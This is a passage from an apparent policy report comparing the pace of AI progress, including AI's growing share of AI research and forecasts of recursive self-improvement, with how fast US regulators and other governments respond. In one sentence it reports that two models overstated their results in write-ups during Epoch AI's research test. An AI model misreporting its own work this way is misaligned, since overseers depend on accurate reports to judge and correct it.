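| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 103 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (selected organisations only) | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | 140 |
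| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 153 |

These intervals don't get shorter, but the list leaves out many releases, and adding them would change the result. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then about nine to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with several numbered versions in between. The cycle shrank from 29 months to two or three only if releases like GPT-5.2 count as generations.

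In *The Release Clock*, Segreto attributes part of the change to a one-time switch by companies from saving improvements for a yearly flagship to shipping smaller ones as they go. If capability rises by 14 index points a year, a yearly release brings 14 points and each quarterly release brings 3.5, so the total progress over the year is the same.

More competitors also shorten the interval. If three companies each release one model a year, spaced four months apart, and each new model is the best so far, the top model changes every four months even though each company still has a yearly cycle. According to Globaia, the top place on Epoch AI's index has moved between companies 12 times since March 2023, about once every four months. By contrast, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4, released when OpenAI had few close rivals, stayed at the top longest.

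Frequent small releases still burden anyone who must test each model. METR needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation and skips some models. For a body that writes rules about a given level of capability, the number of releases matters much less than the points gained per year.

### How much of AI research does AI do?

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the pace of progress could keep rising. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help. No company says it has reached that point, but several now publish figures on how much AI contributes to their AI development.

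The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each month how far its model Claude had taken over each one. At the "AI leads" level, Claude takes a high-level request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. That level covered 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August. In August, AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully automated.

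Claude also produced the ratings. They matched staff members' ratings exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. With so much disagreement, the rise from 22% in July to 26% in August might be noise, but the rise from 1% can't plausibly be. The figures don't measure speed, because a person who approves Claude's experiment might have finished it alone in the same time.

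OpenAI measures success on tasks that its researchers delegate. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person days. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that agents were doing three days' work for every day a human researcher worked. OpenAI's November follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

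Success rates varied widely around that average. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. The sample also consists of tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The success rate therefore understates progress if researchers delegate harder tasks as agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. OpenAI itself expects overall research to speed up by less than these measures increase, because research has many other bottlenecks.

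Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, from The News International, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. He was evidently using the term loosely, for AI that helps to build its successors. The October statement deserves more weight until the company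 publishes newer figures, because it drew on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu's was an executive's judgement. The situation may, however, have changed in the two months between them.

### An outside estimate of the speed-up

The best attempt to measure the speed-up directly is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, staffing and computing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

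The main evidence is that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, gained about 15 points a year on the company's version of Epoch AI's index before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

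Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to METR, 1.4 is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, because some of its later speed would have been catching up, but too low if rivals had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

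METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results are consistent with AI making no difference. METR thinks the true gain by late 2025 was probably larger, because the experiment lost some of the developers and tasks that would have benefited most. It also warns that developers' own estimates of their gains can be quite unreliable.

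The companies' thresholds are uncertain for similar reasons. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

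Sceptics often argue that even if AI writes all the code, people will still have to decide which experiments are worth running. Two studies from October 2026 tested this and got quite different results.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tested research judgement separately from coding. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, either a model or a human expert designed experiments for the same coding agent to run, then drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 recruited experts on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

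Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* gave models the harder problem of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

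The results are compatible, since picking the next experiment on a defined problem is easier than finding an idea that changes the problem. Current evidence suggests that AI is much better at picking experiments, though Epoch AI's test is a single case, and most human researchers would presumably fail it too. If companies depend on occasional new methods for much of their progress, finding ideas that change the problem is the skill that would keep shortening the cycle.

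### Why faster coding gives a smaller speed-up

Suppose a share s of a project's time goes on work that AI makes k times faster, and the rest stays as it was. Then

new time / old time = (1 − s) + s/k

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. In a ten-month project, for example, coding might take six months, and meetings, reviews and waiting for experiments the other four. If AI made the coding ten times faster, the project would take 4.6 months, making it about 2.2 times as fast. Making the coding another ten times faster would save only about two more weeks, since the other four months would remain.

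| Share of time that AI speeds up | Overall speed if k = 3 | Overall speed if k = 10 | Limit as k grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 2.5 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 2.9 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Real software shows a gap of this kind. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reported in September 2026. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, the formula gives s of about 0.36. Coding would then be roughly a third of the work of releasing a program, and even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%. The calculation is crude, because 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra code may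 have gone into larger releases.

The formula also helps reconcile the reports from AI companies. If writing code took 20% of the time at Google DeepMind, AI could write all of it instantly and speed up research by at most 1.25 times, which would be hard to detect in an index. At Anthropic, if the tasks that Claude leads once took 26% of the time, speeding them up could make the work overall at most 1.35 times faster, well short of METR's estimate of two. But Claude also collaborates on most of the other tasks. If the tasks it leads became ten times faster, tasks that took another 65% of the time became 1.5 times faster and the remaining 9% didn't change, the work overall would be 1.8 times faster. The multipliers of ten and 1.5 are invented, so this shows only that the companies' figures and METR's could both be right.

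The formula assumes that people do the same amount of each kind of work as before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that they don't. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone have made each researcher more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

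Suppose researchers once spent half their time coding, and every result needs a fixed amount of code. Then even instant coding could only double the output of code, because the other half of the work would still take as long. An eightfold rise means that researchers are now using code for things they didn't do before. Some of this extra code may be valuable, such as a simulation that replaces a slow experiment, in which case the formula would be too pessimistic. But one response to Kwa's post describes a less impressive use, in which a team tests more product ideas and finds good ones about as often as before. Reviewing AI's mistakes can also add to the work that AI doesn't speed up.

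### A century of progress in a decade?

A bolder forecast extends the argument from AI research to technology in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, through more chips and more efficient models. Once AI can do what human researchers do, total research effort would grow at closer to the AI rate. They fear that political decisions would still be made at roughly the old speed.

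Falling research productivity is a weaker objection than it looks. In Bloom and colleagues' data, each chip researcher became 18 times less productive over 43 years of progress. At that rate, productivity would fall about 830-fold over a century of progress. Fitting that century into a decade would also require ten times the pace, so research effort would have to rise about 8,300-fold by the end. With effort growing 25-fold a year, that rise would take less than three years.

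The bottleneck formula gives a stronger objection. A tenfold speed-up requires s to be at least 0.9, even if AI does its part instantly. Everything that AI can't speed up, from building factories to waiting for crops to grow, must fit into a tenth of the time the process takes today. This is easiest to imagine in software and mathematics, and much harder in medicine, where, as Anthropic conceded in a paper described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, no intelligence can learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting. For MacAskill and Moorhouse to be right, AI must think faster and also reduce the need for such steps, for example by getting more from each experiment. *TasteVal* is modest evidence that this can happen in machine learning, where experiments run on computers.

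Forecasts for AI itself are more specific. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that some economic models predict many years of AI progress within months once AI agents automate the research. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the new estimate into its own model. Globaia reports that all six authors now expect an AI in 2027 that can do all the coding at an AI company and match its best researchers' judgement. Three months earlier, all six had put the chance of such fast progress below 4%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the same assessment to mean that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

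These forecasts depend on whether the recent speed-up leads to further acceleration. If it was a single jump and the pace stays at twice the old rate, 2027 will bring what used to be two years' worth of progress. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years' worth. METR saw no clear bottleneck in the following 12 months, but its data fit both possibilities. A record of about a year, from one company, is too short to show whether the pace has settled at a higher rate or is still rising.

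In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously. But they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Software releases have responded only weakly to AI, and generative AI has spread at work only about as fast as the PC did, which supports their argument. A critic could reply that both findings involve AI that still needs a person at most steps, and that agents able to run whole projects might avoid some of the delay.

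If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, slow adoption gives a labour ministry time to respond. It helps a computer security agency less, because a model that finds new ways into a hospital's network can do harm as soon as one attacker uses it.

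## How long do regulators take to respond, and are they getting slower?

Slow adoption helps a ministry only if the ministry can act in time. Marchant's argument that legal institutions are slowing down relies on the ossification thesis, which holds that accumulated requirements have made US rulemaking slow. Researchers have tested the thesis by timing thousands of federal rules. Their results range from a few months to nearly two decades, mostly because they measured from different starting points and studied different kinds of rules.

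### How an agency makes a rule

A US statute often sets a goal and leaves an agency to write the binding details. For most important rules, the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final version, a process called notice and comment. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the procedure. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which considers how the United States might license AI models, gives the usual comment period and the limits on White House review. The table combines information from both sources for a major rule, roughly one that affects the economy by $100 million or more.

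| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The agency gathers evidence and drafts a proposed rule | No general limit |
| The White House budget office reviews the draft | Up to 90 days |
| The agency publishes the draft and takes comments | 30 to 60 days |
| The agency considers the comments and writes the final rule | No general limit |
| The budget office reviews the final rule | Up to 90 days |
| The agency publishes the rule, and Congress can reject it | At least 60 days before it takes effect |

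The upper limits for the four steps with a stated length add up to 300 days. If everyone meets those limits, a rule that takes seven years spends more than six years in the two steps without a limit. Reviewers don't always meet them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions a worker safety rule that spent three years in White House review.

### Why the measurements differ

The best-known slow regulator is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets US workplace safety standards. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took between 15 months and 19 years, with an average of more than seven years. Officials and outside experts blamed growing procedural requirements, a demanding standard of judicial review, and shifting priorities. When OSHA focused on one standard, work on several others stalled.

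Some of the delay came from factors other than procedure, such as how much an agency already knew about the hazards it regulates. Mine safety inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, so their agency already knows a good deal about mine hazards, while OSHA has to arrange time-consuming site visits to learn about the hazards it regulates. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told GAO that a legal duty to review certain air standards regularly had helped them set standards, but OSHA has no such duty.

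Other studies give much shorter times. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) reports on a University of Wisconsin study of all federal agencies by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee. Cato timed 361 major rules. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, covers "economically significant" rules, which are much the same as major rules. Medical Xpress (2014) describes a study of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) most important rules.

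| Rules timed | Start of the clock | Time to the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies, 1983–2006 | Publication of the draft | Median 12 months, mean 18 months |
| 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First official listing | Median 401 days |
| Economically significant rules, 1996–2016 | First official listing | Mean 2.4 years |
| OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | Start of development | Mean over 7 years |
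| The FDA's most important rules, 2000–2012 | Work before the draft | Median 7.3 years |

The starting point can matter more than anything the agency does. Weissman (2016), in testimony to Congress on behalf of Public Citizen, traced the EPA's rule on mercury from power plants. The EPA first proposed to regulate the mercury in 2000. It issued a rule in 2005, and a court threw that rule out in 2008 because the agency had used the wrong part of the Clean Air Act. In 2010 the EPA promised in a legal settlement to start again, and in 2011 it both published a new draft and made it final. A study that starts its clock at the draft would record less than a year for the second rule. Counting from 2000 gives eleven years. (The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the EPA should have considered costs first, but by the time the agency had supplied the missing analysis, most utilities had already complied.)

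Cato and Public Citizen both measure from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the twice-yearly list in which agencies announce the rules they are working on. Measuring from this point includes some of the time agencies spend preparing a rule, but not reliably. Cato acknowledges that agencies sometimes begin work before listing a rule and sometimes list one before doing much work. Nou and Stiglitz, who compared the Agenda with three decades of published rules, note that critics have accused agencies of leaving rules off it to avoid political opposition.

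The two groups' results don't necessarily conflict, because 13 months is a median and almost two and a half years is a mean. Suppose an agency finishes ten rules, of which six take one year, three take three years and one takes ten. The median is one year and the mean is two and a half. Cato's data are skewed in the same way, with about 46% of rules taking less than a year and 11% taking more than five.

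The time measured also depends on which rules are counted. The agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, has to update its payment rates every year, and its median major rule took just over a year. The EPA's air office typically took two and a half years. OSHA issued only four of Cato's 361 rules, and they took a decade on average. Cato's sample also looks incomplete. GAO counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, almost a hundred a year. At that rate, Cato's ten-year period should have produced about a thousand rules, and Cato doesn't explain the difference.

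Public Citizen, which wants more regulation, and Cato, which wants less, each chose the average that suits its case. Public Citizen's average is probably more relevant to the pacing problem, because rules for unfamiliar technologies tend to start with little evidence and meet organised opposition. This makes them more like OSHA standards than like the yearly update of Medicare's prices.

Cato is right, however, that the same procedure can run much faster when an administration wants it to. Congress passed large reforms of banking and health insurance in 2010, and agencies had finished 61 major rules under the two laws by the end of 2012. Cato doesn't consider this a success, because analysis suffers when agencies hurry. But the speed shows that much of the usual delay comes from what an agency chooses to work on.

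All of these measurements start after Congress has acted, and an agency can wait a long time before it begins work on a rule. Another study, which its researchers described in The Regulatory Review, measured how long the Interior Department took to issue its first draft rule after a statute gave it new powers. The median was just over a year when the statute gave narrow instructions and many years when it gave broad ones. Legislators often write broad statutes so that an agency can keep up with new technology, but these results suggest that the first rule under such statutes takes longer to appear.

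### Did rulemaking ossify in the 1970s?

Finding out whether regulators have slowed down requires comparing their response times with earlier ones. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) provides the main comparison. It covers the rules that the Interior Department, which manages federal land, national parks and endangered species, made through notice and comment between 1950 and 1990. The department issued 2,718 final rules in that period. Legal scholars had dated ossification to the mid-to-late 1970s, so Yackee and Yackee compared drafts published up to 1975 with later ones.

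| | Drafts from 1950–1975 | Drafts from 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Final within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final within one year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Time for 90% to become final | About 1 year | About 2 years |
| Drafts that ever became final rules | 89% | 88% |

This study's data show that rulemaking slowed substantially, though writers often cite it as evidence of no slowdown. Yackee and Yackee describe the slowdown as their strongest evidence of a change, but they dispute that the later rules took *too long*. Most still became final within a year, only 17 took five years or more, and the department was issuing over 50% more rules a year than before.

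They also argue that the extra time may have had some benefit. They found that the average draft of a National Park Service rule grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and the average final rule from 849 to 4,014. In 1959 the Park Service answered all public comments on one rule with a single clause saying that it had considered the relevant matters. In 1986 it used nearly 6,000 words to answer comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House. By then the agency had to give its reasons, though whether that justified the longer wait is debatable.

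Part of the slowdown came from a change in the mix of rules. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave the Fish and Wildlife Service the job of deciding which species to protect, which requires scientific evidence and can provoke fierce opposition. The Service finished just under 60% of these rules within a year, while it still finished nearly all its other rules in that time. But the Park Service and the Bureau of Land Management slowed about as much, so the change in mix doesn't explain the whole slowdown.

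Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied on behalf of the scholars who hold the thesis. Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, admits that he isn't neutral, and praises the study while rejecting its conclusion. (He also calls the difference between the two periods "relatively small", which undersells the best evidence for his own side.)

His main complaint is that Yackee and Yackee started the clock too late. Courts strike down a final rule if the draft didn't foreshadow it, or didn't disclose the studies behind it. An agency therefore has to do most of its work before it publishes anything. To estimate the missing time, Pierce uses a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of ninety EPA rules on toxic air pollutants, which took an average of 4 years before the draft and 1.5 years after it. Scaling up a rule that took two years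 from draft to final gives

total time = 2 years × (4 + 1.5) / 1.5 ≈ 7.3 years

Pierce concludes that most of the Interior Department's rules actually took six to eight years to complete. Rules may also keep changing after that. The EPA often kept amending its rules for years after they were final, in response to petitions and lawsuits.

Pierce is clearly right that the measurement started late, but 7.3 years is too high for a typical rule. The calculation starts from two years, the time it took for 90% of the later rules to become final, so it describes the slow end of the range. Since 40% were final by day 200 and 65% by day 365, the median was about nine months, and the same multiplier turns that into a little under three years. The multiplier is also doubtful, because it comes from some of the most technical and contested rules that any agency writes. There is no particular reason to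 expect a rule about park signs to need the same proportion of preparation.

The correction also gives no evidence about the trend, because it raises the estimates for both periods by the same factor. Showing that preparation had become longer would require timing it before 1976 as well, which neither Wagner and her co-authors nor Yackee and Yackee did. Park Service drafts tripled in length, which suggests that preparation did take longer. If so, the true slowdown was larger than the one in the table.

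Pierce also objects that most rules are uncontroversial, and that nobody claims those have ossified. The thesis concerns the hundred or so economically significant rules each year, though he concedes that its supporters, himself included, often state it too broadly. His objection is fair, since an average over thousands of routine rules could easily hide a serious delay in the few that matter most. But the narrower thesis had little systematic evidence behind it either. Pierce acknowledges that most studies of economically significant rules had looked at only one or a few, and calls this a major gap.

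The remaining dispute is about the dividing date. According to Pierce, courts made rulemaking slow in the 1960s and early 1970s by demanding oral hearings and encyclopaedic explanations. The Supreme Court then removed some of the burden by ruling in 1973 and 1978 that courts could not impose such hearings on agencies. So a comparison of the years before and after 1975 is between two ossified periods. Pierce would prefer to divide at 1906, when Congress first imposed procedures on an agency and told courts to review its decisions.

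This objection doesn't fit the results well. If rulemaking was already slow by 1970 and the Supreme Court then made it easier, rules should have taken less time after 1975, or at least no more, but they took much longer. About 90% of the rules in the earlier group were final within a year, even though that group includes the years when Pierce thinks courts were slowing rulemaking. The courts may have slowed other agencies first, but Interior's record doesn't show an early slowdown.

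How long regulators should take is partly a value judgment. Pierce proposes deferring to Congress and checking how often agencies meet the deadlines it sets in statutes. Pierce cites a 1985 study that found the EPA had met 17% of 328 such deadlines. That is a poor record, though Congress can set deadlines that no agency could meet.

### What has happened since the 1980s?

The slowdown doesn't seem to have continued for ordinary rules. In the all-agency study, the median time from draft to final rule was ten months in 1987 and stayed between nine and thirteen months for the next twenty years. Differences between agencies were far larger than any change over time. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration took a median of three months, and the FDA took 24.

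The same study tested whether the requirements that supposedly cause ossification are associated with longer delays. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, they were associated with shorter delays, and the result was statistically significant. For example, rules that had to go through White House review moved faster after the draft than comparable rules that didn't. This may only be because agencies prepare such rules more carefully before publishing the draft, and the study measured time from the draft onward. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each added requirement simply adds months.

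The best evidence of a recent slowdown is for the most important rules, those classed as economically significant. Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016) found that such rules finished in 2015 took an average of 3.4 years, the longest in records going back to 1996. Those finished in the first half of 2016 averaged 3.8 years.

These figures group rules by the year they were finished, so an agency that completes long-delayed rules will appear to be slowing down. In 2016 OSHA completed a rule on silica dust that had taken more than 19 years. Agencies finish about a hundred such rules a year, or fifty in half a year. If 49 of them took the usual 2.4 years and the other took 19, the average would be 2.7 years. Four rules as old as that would raise it to 3.7. 2016 was also the last year of a presidency, when officials have a strong incentive to finish whatever is nearly done. Grouping rules by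 the year they started would avoid this problem but leave out unfinished rules, which would make agencies look too fast.

Public Citizen also found that economically significant rules took 4.4 years when the agency issued an additional early notice asking for ideas, about twice as long as rules without one. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that the notice might cause the delay or might just be a sign that the rule was already complicated or contentious.

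These duration studies end in 2016, and more recent data mostly count rules rather than time them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022) finds that agencies have published fewer rules each year since at least the mid-1990s. Each rule may have become harder to make, but agencies could equally be combining more into one document, or Congress may have asked for less. The annual count also changes with politics. *The week in regulations* (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that final rules fell from 3,248 in 2024 to 2,441 in 2025, the year a new administration took office, and are on course for about 3,000 in 2026.

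FRTracker's *Regulatory Velocity*, an online tool still in beta, gives a median of 168 days from draft to final rule for 100 rules over the latest 24 months. The sample is small, and if the draft and final rule must both fall within those 24 months, it leaves out every rule that took longer than two years.

Agencies aren't skipping the draft stage for major rules any more often than before. If notice and comment were becoming unbearably slow, we would expect them to do so more, since the law allows it when they have good cause, such as an emergency. GAO's 2026 report covers 1,177 major rules, of which agencies issued 128 without a prior draft. The pandemic accounts for 55 of those. The other 73 amount to about six a year, and GAO saw little variation from year to year outside the pandemic. Agencies may still be avoiding the procedure in less visible ways, such as by issuing informal guidance.

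The record shows that rulemaking slowed markedly around the 1970s, after which the time taken for ordinary rules stayed about the same for at least two decades. The most important rules may have become slower again by 2015. If the pacing problem depends on institutions slowing down continuously, this evidence doesn't fully support it, though an agency that takes seven years is slow enough to cause trouble even if it isn't getting slower.

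### From first use to first safety law

Rulemaking studies also miss part of the response to a new technology, because their measurements begin only after someone has passed a law or decided that an old one applies. The table shows the longer lag, from first use to the first federal safety law or rule, for six technologies in the United States.

| Technology | First use | First federal safety law or rule | Lag | What prompted it |
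|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1807 | 1838 | 31 years | Boiler explosions that killed passengers |
| Railways | 1830 | 1893 | 63 years | Deaths and injuries among railway workers |
| Cars | 1896 | 1966 | 70 years | Rising road deaths and Ralph Nader's campaign against unsafe cars |
| Aircraft | 1903 | 1926 | 23 years | Crashes, and an industry that wanted federal rules |
| Internet | 1983 | 1986 | 3 years | Break-ins by computer hackers |
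| Consumer drones | 2010 | 2015 | 5 years | Pilots' reports of drones near aircraft |

The lag more than doubles between steamboats and cars, then falls sharply. Regulators responded to drones fourteen times faster than to cars, which, taken at face value, is evidence against the pacing problem.

However, each entry depends on what counts as a law and what counts as first use. Connecticut set a speed limit for cars in 1901, only five years after the first American manufacturer began selling them. The 1966 law was the first to let the federal government set safety standards for vehicles. The internet's three years end with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which made it a crime to break into computers but put no duties on companies that run online services. First use could also be dated earlier. The internet's predecessor, ARPANET, began in 1969, and the US military was firing missiles from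 drones in 2001, nine years before hobbyists could buy a popular camera drone.

| Technology | Shortest reasonable count | Longest reasonable count |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 31 years (1807 to the first federal act, 1838) | 45 years (to the much stronger act of 1852) |
| Railways | 10 years (1830 to government inspectors in Britain, 1840) | 63 years (to the US act of 1893) |
| Cars | 5 years (1896 to Connecticut's speed limit, 1901) | 70 years (to the federal act of 1966) |
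| Aircraft | 8 years (1903 to Connecticut's licensing law, 1911) | 23 years (to the federal act of 1926) |
| Internet | 3 years (1983 to the computer crime act, 1986) | 29 years (1969 to the children's online privacy act, 1998) |
| Drones | 5 years (2010 to federal registration, 2015) | 15 years (2001 to federal rules for commercial flights, 2016) |

Neither column shows the lag growing. By the longest counts, it has fallen a great deal since the car. By the shortest, it fell during the nineteenth century and has stayed between three and eight years since. But six cases can't establish a trend, especially since they were chosen because a law eventually arrived, which leaves out technologies that don't yet have one.

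The lag between a technology's introduction and its regulation could shrink without legislatures acting any faster, because it includes the time the technology takes to spread widely enough to hurt people. Adoption has sped up since the nineteenth century. If Congress always acted ten years after the first thousand deaths, the lag would shrink as those deaths came sooner.

Later technologies also tend to come under institutions that already exist. Congress had to create a body of steamboat inspectors from nothing, but drones came under the Federal Aviation Administration, which already regulated aircraft. The agency published a draft rule for commercial drone flights in February 2015 and made it final 16 months later. In December 2015 it also required owners to register their drones, and issued that rule without a draft. But an existing agency can still lack the power it needs. In 2017 a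 court held that a 2012 statute barred the agency from making hobbyists register model aircraft, and Congress restored the requirement with a new law later that year. Agencies still issue some drone rules without a draft. A July 2026 rule on the powers of local police and prisons to stop drones was issued in final form, with comments invited afterwards, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026).

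The steamboat case is also Pierce's favourite example of how fast an agency can be without courts and compulsory procedures. After the act of 1852, a federal board set standards for boilers and licensed the people who ran them, and within five years explosions had fallen by 80%. The modern road safety agency took almost twenty years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard. The board's record is impressive, but Pierce makes the same mistake he finds in Yackee and Yackee, because he counts only from 1852, when Americans had been travelling by steamboat for 45 years.

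Much of the delay before the older laws reflected what governments wanted, not how fast they could work. According to the American Historical Association (2024), American railways usually received construction subsidies first, then regulation of prices and service, and safety rules only once the industry was mature. Companies generally resisted regulation, but less so when the alternative was different rules in every state, since a single federal regulator was easier to deal with. Aviation's leaders asked for federal rules because they thought passengers would not trust aeroplanes without them, which helps explain why those rules took 23 years to arrive for aircraft and 70 for cars.

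Disasters set the timing of many of these laws. The association records that critics have long called the US aviation authorities "tombstone" agencies for acting only after people die. Financial regulators responded similarly to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. It became possible in the United States in 1998. Twelve years later, in May 2010, share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and about five weeks after that regulators issued new rules for halting trade in individual shares.

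## How quickly have governments and safety bodies responded to AI?

The United States took decades to pass federal safety laws for steamboats and cars, but some governments have responded to AI within days. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their release. Other responses have been far slower. Members of the United Nations discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing to start drafting rules.

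The table divides each response into three stages. The observing stage starts with the event that drew attention and ends with the first formal proposal, or with the incident that triggered an order. The deciding stage ends when the institution adopts the measure, and the last stage ends when the measure applies. For laws about general-purpose models, the observing stage starts with ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. For the EU's high-risk rules, it starts with a European Commission policy paper of February 2020, and for the US testing framework, with the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

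| Response | Observing | Deciding | Putting into effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | Within 3 days | Within the same 3 days | Same evening | 3 days |
| US voluntary testing framework | 8 weeks | 9 weeks | At once, for companies that join | 4 months |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | 16 weeks | 10 days | A day or two | 4 months |
| China's generative AI rules | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 8.5 months |
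| EU duties for general-purpose models | 6 months | 12 months | 14 months | 32 months |
| California's frontier AI law | 14 months | 20 months | 3 months | 37 months |
| New York's frontier AI law | 27 months | 9.5 months | 12.5 months | 49 months |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | 14 months | 38 months | 42 months | 7.8 years |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | 13 years | 2 years allowed for a draft | Not started | At least 15 years |

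The start dates are judgements, as they were for older technologies. California's law took 37 months by the start date used here, but 23 if counted from the state's first bill on the subject.

Three of the four fastest responses came from institutions using powers they already had. Italy's data protection authority applied privacy law ten days after a leak exposed some ChatGPT users' data. China's internet regulator built on its existing rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The Commerce Department used export law. The fourth response, the US testing framework, needed no new power because it is voluntary on paper.

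### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It called for a ban on a few uses. Companies that make "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or helps to run a power grid, would have to manage the systems' risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

This design had no obvious place for a model without a particular use. ChatGPT came out 19 months into the process, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the models behind such products. The political deal of December 2023 gave general-purpose models their own chapter. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, they must also test for serious risks and report incidents. The Act entered into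 force on 1 August 2024, as the law firm Cooley notes.

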